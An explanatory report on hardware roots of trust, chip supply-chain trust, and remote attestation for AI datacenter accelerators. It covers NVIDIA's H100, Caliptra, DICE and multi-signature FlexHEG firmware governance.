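# Hardware roots of trust and trusted chip manufacture for AI datacenters

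## Who takes part in making an AI chip, and what trusting them means

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic that trains and runs machine-learning models. Datacenters hold thousands of them, and many of the people who depend on them are elsewhere, such as customers who rent time on the machines, developers whose models sit in the memory, and governments that want to know what a rival is computing. None of them can look inside the chip, but they can get remote attestation, a signed report that proves a device's identity and recorded software state to a distant verifier. That report depends on a hardware root of trust, the hardware and fixed code that everything running afterwards assumes is correct and does not check. If somebody altered that part of the chip before it left the factory, or kept a copy of its secret key, the report would no longer be trustworthy, but it would look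 the same to the verifier.

A datacenter operator, customer or foreign government that relies on an AI chip relies on the honesty of more than the company named on the package. *The Die is Cast* (Levine, 2020) cites an industry figure of more than 16,000 suppliers for a single semiconductor company. Not all of them could corrupt a chip, so it is useful to identify those that could.

In this field, a trusted party is one whose misconduct could break a security property, whether or not that party is trustworthy. Someone who leaves a house key with a neighbor trusts her in this sense even if he suspects her of stealing. A buyer can therefore improve its position by shortening the list of trusted parties or by gathering evidence about those who stay on it. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, take the second approach and want trust in hardware to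 become something people measure. *CIPHR* (2026), a paper on protecting chip designs, starts from what it calls a zero-trust model, in which any company in the supply chain may be compromised. This is an assumption for analysis, and in practice a buyer still has to get the chip from someone.

### From specification to package

NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator released in 2022, is a convenient chip to follow because outsiders have studied its security in some detail. Its design begins as a specification of function, speed, size and power. Engineers translate this into register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes how the circuit moves and processes data. Software converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, which is in effect a many-layered picture of the chip.

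A chip company seldom writes all of this itself. It licenses IP blocks, which are ready-made circuits, from other firms. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from a blockchain research company, lists memory controllers and clock circuits as typical purchases, and Cadence, Synopsys and Rambus among the sellers. A handful of vendors supply the design software. The foundry, which fabricates the chip, supplies a kit of standard building blocks for its process node (its generation of fabrication technology). According to *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), some design houses also hand the physical layout or the test circuitry to a service firm, which returns a finished layout file. Any of these outside firms could insert something malicious into the design, and Levine adds that a tampered design tool could do so without the engineers' knowledge.

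The foundry or a specialist then turns the layout into masks, the plates that pattern each layer of the chip onto a silicon wafer. EEJournal reported that researchers at Tallinn University of Technology showed an attacker could still alter the design at this stage by introducing a hardware Trojan, a deliberate and hidden change to the circuit, into the mask set.

NVIDIA owns no fabrication plants. In its February 2026 annual report (Form 10-K), it names TSMC and Samsung as foundries that make its wafers. A foundry must receive a chip's complete layout, and *EVHA* (2022), an overview of chip inspection methods, gives that as one reason researchers have worried about foundries more than about anyone else. According to *A Tutorial on Design Obfuscation* (2021), a dishonest foundry might insert a Trojan, copy the design, reverse-engineer it, or produce more chips than the contract allows and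 sell the surplus. Only the Trojan directly harms the chip's user, while the other offences mostly hurt the design house. Much of the research on untrusted foundries is written from the design house's point of view, so some of its remedies are less useful to a datacenter customer than they first appear.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory dies that sit in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA buys it from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. The memory supplier matters because an H100 has to hold code and data unencrypted in that memory while it works on them, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. A model's weights would therefore pass through an altered stack in readable form. A supplier can also pass a design inspection and still ship a tampered die. *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* (2020),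 which deals with packages that combine dies from several firms, describes a supplier that delivers clean RTL (the code describing the chip's logic) for inspection but ships a die with a Trojan in it.

Chips are tested during and after packaging, and testers can do harm simply by failing to reject a bad part, which then goes to customers. According to Flashbots, as many as ten parties may handle a chip between fabrication and delivery.

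### Keys, signatures and firmware

Before a chip can prove its identity it needs a secret, and the rest of the subject depends on a few ideas from cryptography.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a hash. Comparing its 256-bit hash with the expected hash is therefore enough to check that a large program is the expected one.

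A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everybody. To sign a message, the owner combines its hash with the private key:

signature = Sign(private key, hash(message))

Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits the message. The check fails if even one bit of the message has changed, or if the signer used a different private key. A valid signature proves only that somebody with the private key signed those exact bytes, and doesn't show how many people have a copy of the key.

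A verifier also needs to know whose public key it is using. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person or device. The signer, called a certificate authority, has its own public key, which may need a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root key that the verifier accepts without further proof. This sequence is called a certificate chain. According to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, each H100 has a unique private key burned into its fuses at production, and NVIDIA's own certificate authority certifies the matching public key. The H100's certificate chain therefore ends at NVIDIA.

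Whoever puts the key into a chip is in a sensitive position. In key injection, a common method, that party generates the key outside the chip and writes it in, so it can keep a copy.

Firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip, depends on signatures too. NVIDIA has authenticated its GPU firmware since the Volta generation, several years before the H100. On the H100, a small security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on important firmware images before launching them. This blocks versions of these images that NVIDIA hasn't signed, but it also means that whoever controls NVIDIA's signing key can change how the chip behaves long after it is manufactured.

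### From the factory to the rack

NVIDIA uses contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet to assemble, test and package its final products. A dishonest assembler could add an extra chip to the circuit board without altering any of the others. *Bloomberg Businessweek* claimed in 2018 that this had happened to datacenter motherboards. Levine treats the events as unverifiable but the method as realistic, which seems right.

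The H100's confidential-computing mode is meant to shield a customer's data from the machine's operator. It works only together with a protected environment on the server's ordinary processor, made by Intel or AMD, as NVIDIA engineers describe in Communications of the ACM. So the customer also trusts parties that a GPU buyer may not expect: the processor's maker, that maker's foundry and whoever installed the processor's keys.

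*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) traces how microcontrollers change hands during distribution, board assembly and later repair, and finds that no single company sees the whole path. Accelerators probably change hands fewer times than these cheap parts, but their route can include other stops. In February 2026 the US government licensed NVIDIA to sell small numbers of its H200 accelerator to particular customers in China, on condition that the chips first go through an inspection in the United States. By the time of its filing, NVIDIA had earned nothing under the license. For a Chinese buyer, the inspection adds a stop in a rival country, whatever the inspectors do there.

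| Stage | Who does it | What a dishonest party could change or withhold | What it could copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Chip company, with major customers | Omit or weaken a protection | Product plans |
| Licensed circuit blocks | IP vendors | Hide a function in a block; refuse a license | Little |
| Design software and process kit | Software vendors; foundry | Alter the circuit during conversion; refuse a license | Designs, if the tools leak them |
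| Logic and layout | Chip company, sometimes service firms | Add, remove or weaken circuits | The full design |
| Masks | Foundry or mask maker | Edit or exchange a mask | The layout |
| Wafer fabrication | Foundry | Add circuits or alter materials; withhold capacity | The layout; surplus chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | Memory makers | Supply an altered stack; withhold supply | Data in use, through an altered stack |
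| Packaging | Foundry or packaging contractor | Swap a die or change its wiring | Keys already in an unprotected chip |
| Testing | Foundry, contractor or chip company | Pass bad parts; suppress a finding | Test data; unprotected keys |
| Key installation and certificates | Chip company or contractor | Install a known key; certify a fake; refuse a certificate | Device private keys |
| Firmware | Chip company | Sign harmful code; withhold repairs | Data the firmware can reach |
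| Server assembly | Contract manufacturers | Add or replace a component on the board | Board designs |
| Shipping and inspection | Carriers, distributors, officials | Substitute or open a device; hold it back | Whatever physical access exposes |
| Installation and operation | Datacenter operator | Tamper with the machine; block updates | Whatever physical access exposes |

Each row is a role, and one company often fills several. NVIDIA's filing lists Samsung as both a foundry and a memory supplier. Flashbots points out that Intel designs and fabricates the processors behind its own protected environments and also runs the service that attests to them. A scheme that removes the need to trust a company at one stage may still require trusting it at another.

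*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, scores the danger of Trojans when dishonest parties cooperate. Severity is 10 when the designer, the integrator (who combines the circuit blocks) and the manufacturer all collude, 8 without the manufacturer, and 6 without the designer. The paper reasons that a designer knows the circuit well enough to choose an extremely rare trigger, while a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to notice. As the paper makes clear, the scores are rankings rather than measurements, and they cover only Trojans. Still, they are in tension with the usual emphasis on foundries. Moving fabrication to a friendlier country does little for a buyer who distrusts the company that designs the chip.

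### Three properties that can fail separately

Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, lists the assumptions a user must make about a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's operator and other software. Three concern production: the design is honest, the chip matches the design, and nobody else knows the secret keys. Each of these can fail while the other two hold, although people use the phrase "secure chip" to cover all three. The remaining assumptions concern attacks on the finished device and on its attestation reports.

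The vendor of a licensed memory controller could hide a function in its design that halts the controller when a particular pattern of data arrives. Even if the foundry reproduced the layout perfectly and the device key stayed secret, anyone who knew the pattern could stop a rack of machines, and every attestation report would still verify. Comparing chips with one another would not reveal the function, because they would all contain it. An honest design here means one in which nobody has hidden anything. It may still contain mistakes, which Bellemare treats as a separate problem.

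The second property can fail without sabotage. The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), written for the US National Science Foundation, warns that defective chips are escaping factory tests at a rate at least ten times the industry's targets, across all types of datacenter compute chip. The designers of such a chip were honest and its key may be safe, but the silicon doesn't do what the design specifies. This gives less reason to hope that routine testing will expose sabotage, because searches for tampering rely heavily on the same quality-control methods, Levine notes, and a saboteur tries to evade them.

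In the third case, a contractor injects keys into a batch of chips that were designed and made without tampering, and keeps a list of the keys. Anyone with a key from that list can set up an ordinary computer that poses as a genuine protected chip and signs reports that pass every check. The customer encrypts data for what looks like secure hardware, and the key holder reads it. Flashbots presents this as a weakness of the process, without a documented case. It is also the hardest of the three to discover by inspection, because a copied key need not leave any mark on the chip, whereas a Trojan has to exist somewhere in the silicon.

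### Three kinds of adversary

How likely any of this is depends on who would want to do it and what they could do without being caught. For most arguments about AI hardware, it is enough to consider three adversaries.

A commercial cheat wants money and will usually give up when cheating costs more than it earns. It may be a foundry selling surplus chips, a distributor relabeling rejected parts or a datacenter owner dodging a license condition. The US Government Accountability Office showed how little cheating can cost. In 2011 it set up a fictitious company and asked online vendors for military-grade chips under part numbers that did not exist. Vendors in China made at least 40 offers, and a handful of them delivered something.

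A compromised insider is an employee whom somebody has bribed, threatened or planted. The employer is honest and may have good reason to catch them. Bellemare quotes a claim that "it takes only one malicious employee to compromise the security of a component". This is clearly true for some jobs, since a person with unsupervised access to a firmware signing key needs no accomplice, but it is overstated for others. A mask technician can reach only the masks, and would have to get past colleagues who check the work or a rule that two people must approve a change.

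A state that controls a company on its territory can remove those obstacles. It can order the management to cooperate, forbid anyone to talk about it, and do the same at a nearby packaging plant. The collusion that Rekhi and colleagues score could come about this way. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that a state's laboratories could open and modify individual chips, but that doing so to thousands would be economically implausible. Corrupting the supply chain is the more serious threat, because one change in a design or at a foundry affects an entire production run.

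Users of the same chip may fear interference from different states. NVIDIA is an American company, and it says its supply chain is still mainly concentrated in Asia. A Chinese datacenter operator may worry about what the US government could require NVIDIA to do, while an American agency using the same model of chip may worry that another state could put pressure on the factories.

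## Roots of trust: boot code, identity keys and the authority to sign firmware

The root of trust on a datacenter chip usually consists of a small processor, a read-only memory (ROM) with the first instructions that processor runs, circuits for hashing and signing, and a bank of fuses, which are memory bits that a factory can set once and nobody can reset. The open-source root of trust in *Caliptra*, a specification from the open-hardware consortium CHIPS Alliance, should take up less than one square millimeter of a large chip. Because the root of trust runs before anything else on the chip, nothing else there can check it, and a flaw or backdoor in it undermines every later check.

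The term "root of trust" is easily confused with related ones. A trusted execution environment (TEE), which shields a running program from the machine's operator, relies on a root of trust to ensure that the right code sets up that protection. A chip can have a root of trust without offering a TEE. A hardware security module stores keys and uses them on request without revealing them, but if it plays no part in starting the machine, it is not the machine's root of trust. Some separate security chips do serve as roots of trust. Google's Titan does so for whole servers that hold Google's TPU v5p accelerators, according to dotmagazine (2026).

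A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that yields a device-specific secret from random manufacturing variation. Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks*, use memory cells whose uninitialized state depends on microscopic differences between dies. Reading many of these cells gives a fingerprint specific to the chip. Somebody has to record the expected readings when enrolling the chip, and the circuit has to correct errors in later readings. A PUF can supply the secret that a root of trust needs, but it doesn't check or record any code.

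CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a separate security chip's checks, for example by inserting a device between the chip and flash memory. The Caliptra root of trust therefore sits inside the processor or accelerator it serves.

### A start-up, step by step

During manufacture, the chip company (the vendor) sets fuses to a 384-bit hash that commits the chip to a short list of the vendor's public keys. The keys are supplied with the firmware, which saves fuse space because a public key for one of the newer quantum-resistant signature schemes takes 2,592 bytes and the hash takes 48. Anybody can put a different key into a firmware file, but the resulting hash won't match the fuses.

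Caliptra then starts roughly as follows:

1. Power comes on, and the hardware starts the small processor in its ROM.
2. The ROM code receives a firmware file, hashes the list of vendor keys at the front and compares the result with the fuses. If they differ, the start-up ends.
3. It checks that the key in use is on the list and that no fuse marks that key as revoked.
4. It verifies the vendor's signature on the file's header, and then a signature by the owner, the company that runs the machine.
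5. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, which in turn contains the hashes of two pieces of firmware. The ROM code recomputes all of them, so signatures on a short header cover every byte of the code.
6. It compares the firmware's security version number with a counter in the fuses.
7. It records the hash of the first piece of firmware, derives a secret for it and hands over control. The first piece does the same for the second, the runtime firmware, which stays in charge while the chip is working.

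Secure boot checks signatures before running code, and measured boot records hashes. Many chips do both, but they protect against different things. Secure boot blocks firmware that no authorized key has signed. It still allows a signed version with a serious bug, and on its own it gives an outsider no information. Measured boot doesn't block any firmware. It leaves a record that a signed report can later carry to a distant verifier, which is useful only if somebody acts on it. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, states that verifiers that merely log what they receive have no effect on security.

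The record sits in registers that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the new code)

Suppose a device starts with firmware A, updates to B without restarting, and then updates to C. If B had a security hole, an attacker may have used it to corrupt data that C inherited. A snapshot of the current firmware would show only C, whether or not the device had run B, but the extended register would have a different value in each case. The log of updates can be stored in unprotected memory, because a falsified log will not reproduce the register's value.

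How much of an accelerator such a record covers depends on how the chip's maker uses Caliptra. In the simpler mode, Caliptra verifies only its own firmware. The rest of the chip has its own ROM, which hashes the next piece of code and passes the hash to Caliptra. If that ROM reports a false hash, Caliptra will store and sign it. CHIPS Alliance includes manipulated measurements in its table of threats but lists no countermeasure. In a newer mode, Caliptra also authorizes the other firmware, so a buyer needs to know which mode a chip uses.

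### An identity that changes with the code

A device could keep one secret key for life and use it to sign a list of hashes. The weakness is that any firmware able to use the key could sign a false list. The scheme known as DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), which the Trusted Computing Group standardized, avoids this by giving each layer of code a different secret:

next secret = KDF(current secret, hash of the next code)

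A KDF, or key derivation function, is a one-way calculation. Anyone who knows the inputs can compute the output, but the output doesn't reveal the secret input. Each layer computes the next layer's secret and passes it on without revealing its own.

Call the device's original secret S0, the first piece of firmware F and the runtime firmware R. A normal start-up gives

S1 = KDF(S0, hash(F))

S2 = KDF(S1, hash(R))

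Each secret produces a key pair. Before handing over control, F uses its own private key to sign a certificate that contains the runtime's public key and hash(R). A verifier can follow the chain of certificates from the vendor down to the running code.

Now let somebody replace R with an altered version R′, and assume that it carries a valid signature, since otherwise secure boot would have stopped it. S0, S1 and the key pair of F stay the same. The runtime secret becomes

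S2′ = KDF(S1, hash(R′))

This value is unrelated to S2, so R′ has a new key pair, and F issues it a certificate containing hash(R′). The altered firmware cannot impersonate R because it would need S1 to compute S2, and F has withheld S1. It also cannot decrypt data encrypted for the old runtime key.

If the attacker alters F instead, both S1 and S2 change, even though R is untouched. An altered F could issue a certificate with a false hash for R, but a verifier working down the chain reaches F's own certificate first, and the ROM issued that one. The verifier has to trust the ROM as the root, because a malicious ROM could attach the hash of good code to bad code and the scheme would give no protection.

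Caliptra also feeds the chip's debug state into the calculation. When somebody opens the debug port, the hardware clears the secrets and substitutes a publicly known value, so a chip being debugged cannot keep its normal identity.

Every legitimate repair also produces a different identity, so a changed identity is not in itself a sign of an attack, and the verifier has to know which hashes are good. The Trusted Computing Group observes that a hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit of the code.

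The whole chain starts from S0, so anyone who copied S0 at the factory could compute the chain for any firmware. Caliptra partly addresses this in two ways. First, its random number generator can produce the secret on the chip, so no contractor has to inject secrets and might keep a list of them. The manufacturer may still choose external injection or a mixture of the two. Second, the owner can add a secret of its own in either of two 16-byte slots on the chip. Filling a slot changes the keys from that point on, so an attacker who knows only the factory secret can't compute them. The owner then registers the new identity and accepts no other.

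According to CHIPS Alliance, the owner has to fill the slot in a clean environment and cannot rely on the factory identity alone to confirm that it is talking to the real chip at that moment, because an attacker may be able to imitate that identity. The feature is still useful to a datacenter owner worried about its suppliers, but less useful to a foreign verifier, who may distrust the owner.

### What an open design lets outsiders check

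AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra, which began at the Open Compute Project, an industry group for datacenter hardware, and joined the CHIPS Alliance in December 2022 (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). In the Open Compute Project's *Cloud Security Integrating Trust into Every Chip*, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft said the project arose from a need for "greater transparency and consistency of low-level hardware security". The four founders still run it. Anyone can contribute, but their technical committee decides major issues by a three-quarters vote, according to the slides in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). The latest full hardware release, 2.1, came out in October 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), and engineers from lowRISC, Google and Microsoft have since been extending the tests for version 2.2 (CHIPS Alliance, 2026).

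It is hard to say which AI chips contain Caliptra. The project page, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, lists classes of chip, including GPUs and TPUs, but no products. Early reporting in SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* forecast that Microsoft and Google would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in all compute, networking and storage-controller chips supplied to their datacenters. Axiado claims to have built Caliptra into a product, but that product is a control chip for servers, not an accelerator. AMD (2026) advertises secure boot in its MI400 accelerators, but a company can provide secure boot without Caliptra. A company's role in founding the project doesn't establish that a particular accelerator contains Caliptra.

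OpenTitan is the other well-known open design. The British non-profit company lowRISC hosts it, with Google among the partners. OpenTitan began as a standalone security chip, whereas Caliptra is a block for use inside other chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that rival states could base a security processor that they all accept on OpenTitan or Caliptra. They argue that commercial designs usually assume weaker attackers and are released under time pressure, and that a patient, open process with expert reviewers would probably do better.

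Reviewers of an open design can read the circuit description, simulate it, look for bugs and compile the firmware to see whether its hash matches the one a device reports. NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy, reviewed Caliptra to check, among other things, whether the code clears cryptographic material from memory after use and whether certificates made in debug mode could still chain back to the vendor. Outsiders can review a secret design this way only on terms set by its owner.

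Reviewers can still miss flaws. Aarne and Petrie recall the speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They propose a joint review in which the designers have to justify each choice, so that an odd constant or an unnecessary feature stands out. They concede that a sufficiently suspicious state may insist on designing everything from scratch.

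More importantly for a chip buyer, none of this shows what the foundry made. A public design is evidence only that the design itself contains nothing malicious. The CHIPS Alliance intends companies to use its code unmodified, but a company could change a few lines before sending the layout to the foundry, and the foundry could change the layout. The CHIPS Alliance explicitly excludes foundry integration, physical countermeasures, analog circuits, and testing and initialization after manufacture from the specification.

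### Why the signer stays on the list

The holder of the firmware-signing key can corrupt a chip with any update for as long as the chip is in use, whereas most other parties in the supply chain can do so only while they have the chip.

Fuses set at manufacture commit the chip to the vendor's keys, and no later software can substitute anyone else's. If a signing key is stolen, the vendor can revoke it by setting another fuse and move to the next key. Caliptra has room for four keys of the conventional type. The replacement keys belong to the same vendor, so revocation deals with theft but doesn't let the customer remove the vendor's authority to sign firmware. A customer who loses confidence in the vendor can decline further updates, but then goes without security fixes.

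Harmful firmware with a valid signature may still be unable to read the original device secret. Caliptra's designers assume that an attacker may control all of the changeable code, so they keep the secret in hardware where that code cannot read it. Under DICE, the harmful version also gets its own identity, but that identity is valid, with certificates leading back to the vendor. If the verifier also gets its list of acceptable hashes from the vendor, the vendor can add the harmful version to it. A government with power over the vendor could order this, so a backdoor of the kind that Chinese officials suspect in NVIDIA's chips could arrive years after the sale.

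Publishing each release in a log that nobody can quietly edit would make such an order harder to carry out in secret. The Trusted Computing Group recommends this but notes that a log does not guarantee that anyone inspects its contents.

The owner's signature in step 4 is a more direct limit on the vendor. If the owner has fixed a hash of its keys in the fuses, Caliptra runs only firmware that both the owner and the vendor have signed, so either can block a change. If those fuses are blank, the ROM code accepts whatever owner key comes with the file, though it records the key in the chip's measurements. Requiring both signatures suits a cloud company that wants protection from its supplier. It is much less useful to a regulator or a rival state that wants to check the owner's behavior, because the owner can refuse to sign an update that closes a loophole.

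### Preventing a return to old firmware

A signature does not expire by itself. If version 7 of some firmware has a security hole that version 8 repairs, an attacker could reinstall version 7 because its signature is still valid. Rollback protection prevents this with the version number and counter in step 6. Suppose the vendor gives version 7 the security number 3 and version 8 the number 4. The ROM code will run either version until somebody advances the fuse counter to 4, after which it rejects version 7 despite the valid signature.

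A blown fuse cannot be reset, so each counter can be raised only a limited number of times. Caliptra requires each counter to reach at least 64. The vendor is supposed to raise it only for security problems, so owners can still undo an ordinary update that causes trouble. A vendor can also use a fuse to turn off rollback protection if another component provides it. Caliptra includes that setting in its measurements, so a verifier can see it.

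The same mechanism matters if firmware contains rules that states have agreed on. Aarne and Petrie point out that without it, a state could prove that it had installed the new rules and then secretly return to the old ones. Even with this protection, a state could delay its own update until the others had installed theirs, and then be the only one able to break the new rules.

### Updates that need several signatures

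One way to avoid depending on a single signer is to require valid signatures from m of n listed parties. This requirement is central to flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a proposal to place a small, auditable "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip to monitor the chip and check agreed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) says the power to change those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

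*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives simple pseudocode for the check. The processor hashes the update and goes through the attached signatures. It skips unknown signers and any signer it has already counted, verifies the remaining signatures, and accepts the update once the number of valid ones reaches the threshold. It has to skip repeats because otherwise one party could meet the threshold alone by signing several times.

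If five states share the authority to sign updates and the threshold is three, any three can force an update through against the wishes of the other two. Blocking an update also takes three, because if only two refuse, the other three can still sign. In general, with n parties and a threshold of m, any m can force an update and any n − m + 1 can block it. Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as n − m, which is one too few.

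| Signatures required | Parties that can force an update | Parties needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The 3-of-5 rule also tolerates the theft or loss of up to two keys. A thief with two keys cannot sign an update unless the holder of another key cooperates. If two states lose their keys, the other three can still sign updates, but if a third key were lost, the firmware could never be updated again.

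The merits of a three-of-five threshold depend on how much the states fear each other. A majority could write a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one of the outvoted states. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, and their basic scheme requires all members of a small group of approvers to sign. The drawback is that the approver least worried about a risk can stop the group from acting on it.

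Petrie and Aarne allow an update to change who may approve future updates. Under a plain 3-of-5 rule, three states could therefore use one update to remove the other two from the list of approvers. The designers could require all five signatures to change the list, but they would have to protect the code that counts signatures in the same way. Otherwise, three states could exclude the other two by rewriting that code in an ordinary update.

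"Force" also needs some qualification, because enough signatures make the chip accept an update without installing it. An operator who dislikes the new rules can choose not to install the update. To address this, Petrie and Aarne propose a license that the chip needs periodically to keep working and that specifies the oldest firmware version allowed. Operators could deliver the license by any channel, so the machines would not need an internet connection. Aarne and Petrie describe a related scheme in which each update expires after perhaps three months, and the chip locks if nothing has replaced it.

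Expiry makes a refusal to sign much more powerful. Three refusing states out of five could shut down every chip under the scheme, including those of the other two, by waiting for the firmware to expire. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers extend the life of the current firmware. But a few states could then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly sign an extension of the old firmware for their own datacenters. As one remedy, they suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting updates, though they leave the details to future research.

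The approvers' public keys go into the guarantee processor during assembly. A dishonest assembler could load five keys of its own instead, and then produce enough signatures to approve any update.

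## Remote attestation: what a signed report proves and whom it relies on

A customer or regulator in another country can't see which keys an assembler loaded into a chip or which firmware the chip booted. It has only the messages it receives over a network, part of which the machine's operator may control. Remote attestation lets the customer or regulator draw a narrow conclusion from those messages, but it must trust several other parties to conclude anything useful.

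### Challenge, report, decision

The verifier picks a long random number N, called a nonce, and sends it to the device. The device's root of trust takes the measurements H, which are the hashes from start-up, and signs both together:

report = N, H, Sign(device private key, hash(N, H))

Without the nonce N, an operator could save a report from a day when the machine ran approved firmware, install different firmware, and send the old report. N also has to be unpredictable, because an operator who could guess next month's nonces could have the chip sign a report for each of them today.

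The verifier checks the signature with the device's public key, then follows the certificate chain from that key to the manufacturer's root. NVIDIA publishes two levels of intermediate certificates below its root for devices. A stolen key's certificate still looks valid, so the verifier also checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate in the chain. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes the company's online service for checking this in real time. An attacker could also replay an old "not revoked" response, so the query can include its own nonce, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a field that records whether that nonce matched.

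The verifier next compares H with the reference values, a signed list of the hashes that approved firmware should produce. It then decides under its own policy whether to accept the firmware. For example, it might accept version 8 but refuse version 7, even though both are on the list.

The decision that depends on attestation is usually whether to release a secret. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, has published a standard under which the builder of an AI model keeps the model encrypted until a customer's machine passes attestation. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the protected program supplies a transport key, and the attestation evidence covers that key, the nonce and the program's hash. The holder of the model's decryption key uses the transport key to encrypt it, so an operator relaying the messages can't read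 it.

### What follows from a valid report

If every check passes, the verifier has established that the measurements H were on the list and that someone who could use a private key certified by the manufacturer signed them after the verifier sent N. The verifier needs further assumptions to conclude that a genuine chip is now running acceptable code.

| Premise | Who could make it false |
|---|---|
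| Only the device can use its private key | Whoever installed the key, or anyone who has extracted it |
| The manufacturer certifies only keys inside genuine devices | The certificate authority, or factory staff who send it keys |
| The chip matches an honest design and measures code truthfully | The designer, a circuit vendor or the foundry |
| Code with the listed hashes behaves acceptably | The firmware's author, or whoever compiles the list |
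| That code is still in control | An attacker who exploits a flaw after start-up |
| The verifier gives an honest result | The company running the verification service |

NVIDIA describes attestation as independent confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". "Authentic" depends on the first two premises. "Unmodified" covers only what the device has hashed, and a circuit added at the foundry changes no firmware hash. The evidence does not establish "operating as intended", because a matching hash shows which code started but does not show that the code works.

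### Attesting a server with one GPU

Suppose the developer of a model rents a server with a single NVIDIA GPU and doesn't want the operator to copy the model. The operator normally divides a server into virtual machines, which are software versions of a computer, and manages them with a program called a hypervisor, which can read their memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the main processor helps prevent this. The processor uses Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV technology to create a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hypervisor cannot read.

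NVIDIA's driver runs inside that virtual machine. At start-up it performs a key exchange with the GPU's firmware that gives both the same session key. The operator's software relays the messages but doesn't obtain the key. Attestation follows, and must succeed before the GPU accepts ordinary programs.

From then on, the driver encrypts data and places it in a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that the operator can read, and the GPU fetches and decrypts the data. With a Blackwell GPU (the generation after the H100's Hopper) and a suitable processor, hardware can encrypt the connection directly, without the buffer.

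The developer needs evidence about both the main processor and the GPU. If it checked only the GPU, the operator could read the model in the main processor's memory before it reached the GPU. If it checked only the processor, the confidential virtual machine might send the model to a device that merely behaves like a GPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes how the company's Remote Attestation Service compares the GPU's report and the processor's measurements with reference values before the developer releases any keys. The same post reports that this protection reduced throughput for one large language model on Blackwell Ultra hardware by between 1 and 7.5 percent, depending on the load.

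The verifier also has to check the GPU's mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a developer mode that keeps encryption on but enables the performance counters, which may let an observer infer what a program is doing. The normal confidential mode turns the counters off.

NVIDIA's service returns a signed token with its result. A customer that relies on the token trusts the service to have checked the device's signature. The customer can avoid relying on NVIDIA's service by running the verification itself or by using another company's service, such as Intel's, which accepts evidence from NVIDIA GPUs. However, according to Intel's documentation, even a local verifier gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

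NVIDIA designs the GPU's root of trust, signs its firmware, certifies its key, publishes the hashes that count as good and announces which certificates are no longer valid. The customer can take over only the comparison of the GPU's reported hashes with the published ones. Attestation is independent of the datacenter's operator, which is valuable to somebody renting a machine, but it isn't independent of NVIDIA. It can expose an operator who has changed the vendor's firmware, but not a vendor that lists its own malicious firmware as good. Nertney and Mandakolathur therefore overstate what attestation proves when they write that it confirms that the vendors have done "the right thing", which they say is trusted implicitly after a normal start-up alone.

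Outsiders may not know what a reference value covers. One user who had worked out the whole sequence of checks on Hopper still asked on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also describes an arrangement without virtual machines, Confidential Bare Metal, in which an AI laboratory operates and verifies a dedicated server on somebody else's premises. The laboratory then doesn't have to trust the infrastructure provider's software, but it still has to trust NVIDIA and the processor's maker.

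### From one chip to a rack

Large models need many GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. The protection covers a different amount of that traffic in each generation.

| System | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 GPU | None |
| Hopper, "Protected PCIe" mode | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell, multi-GPU mode | Up to 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
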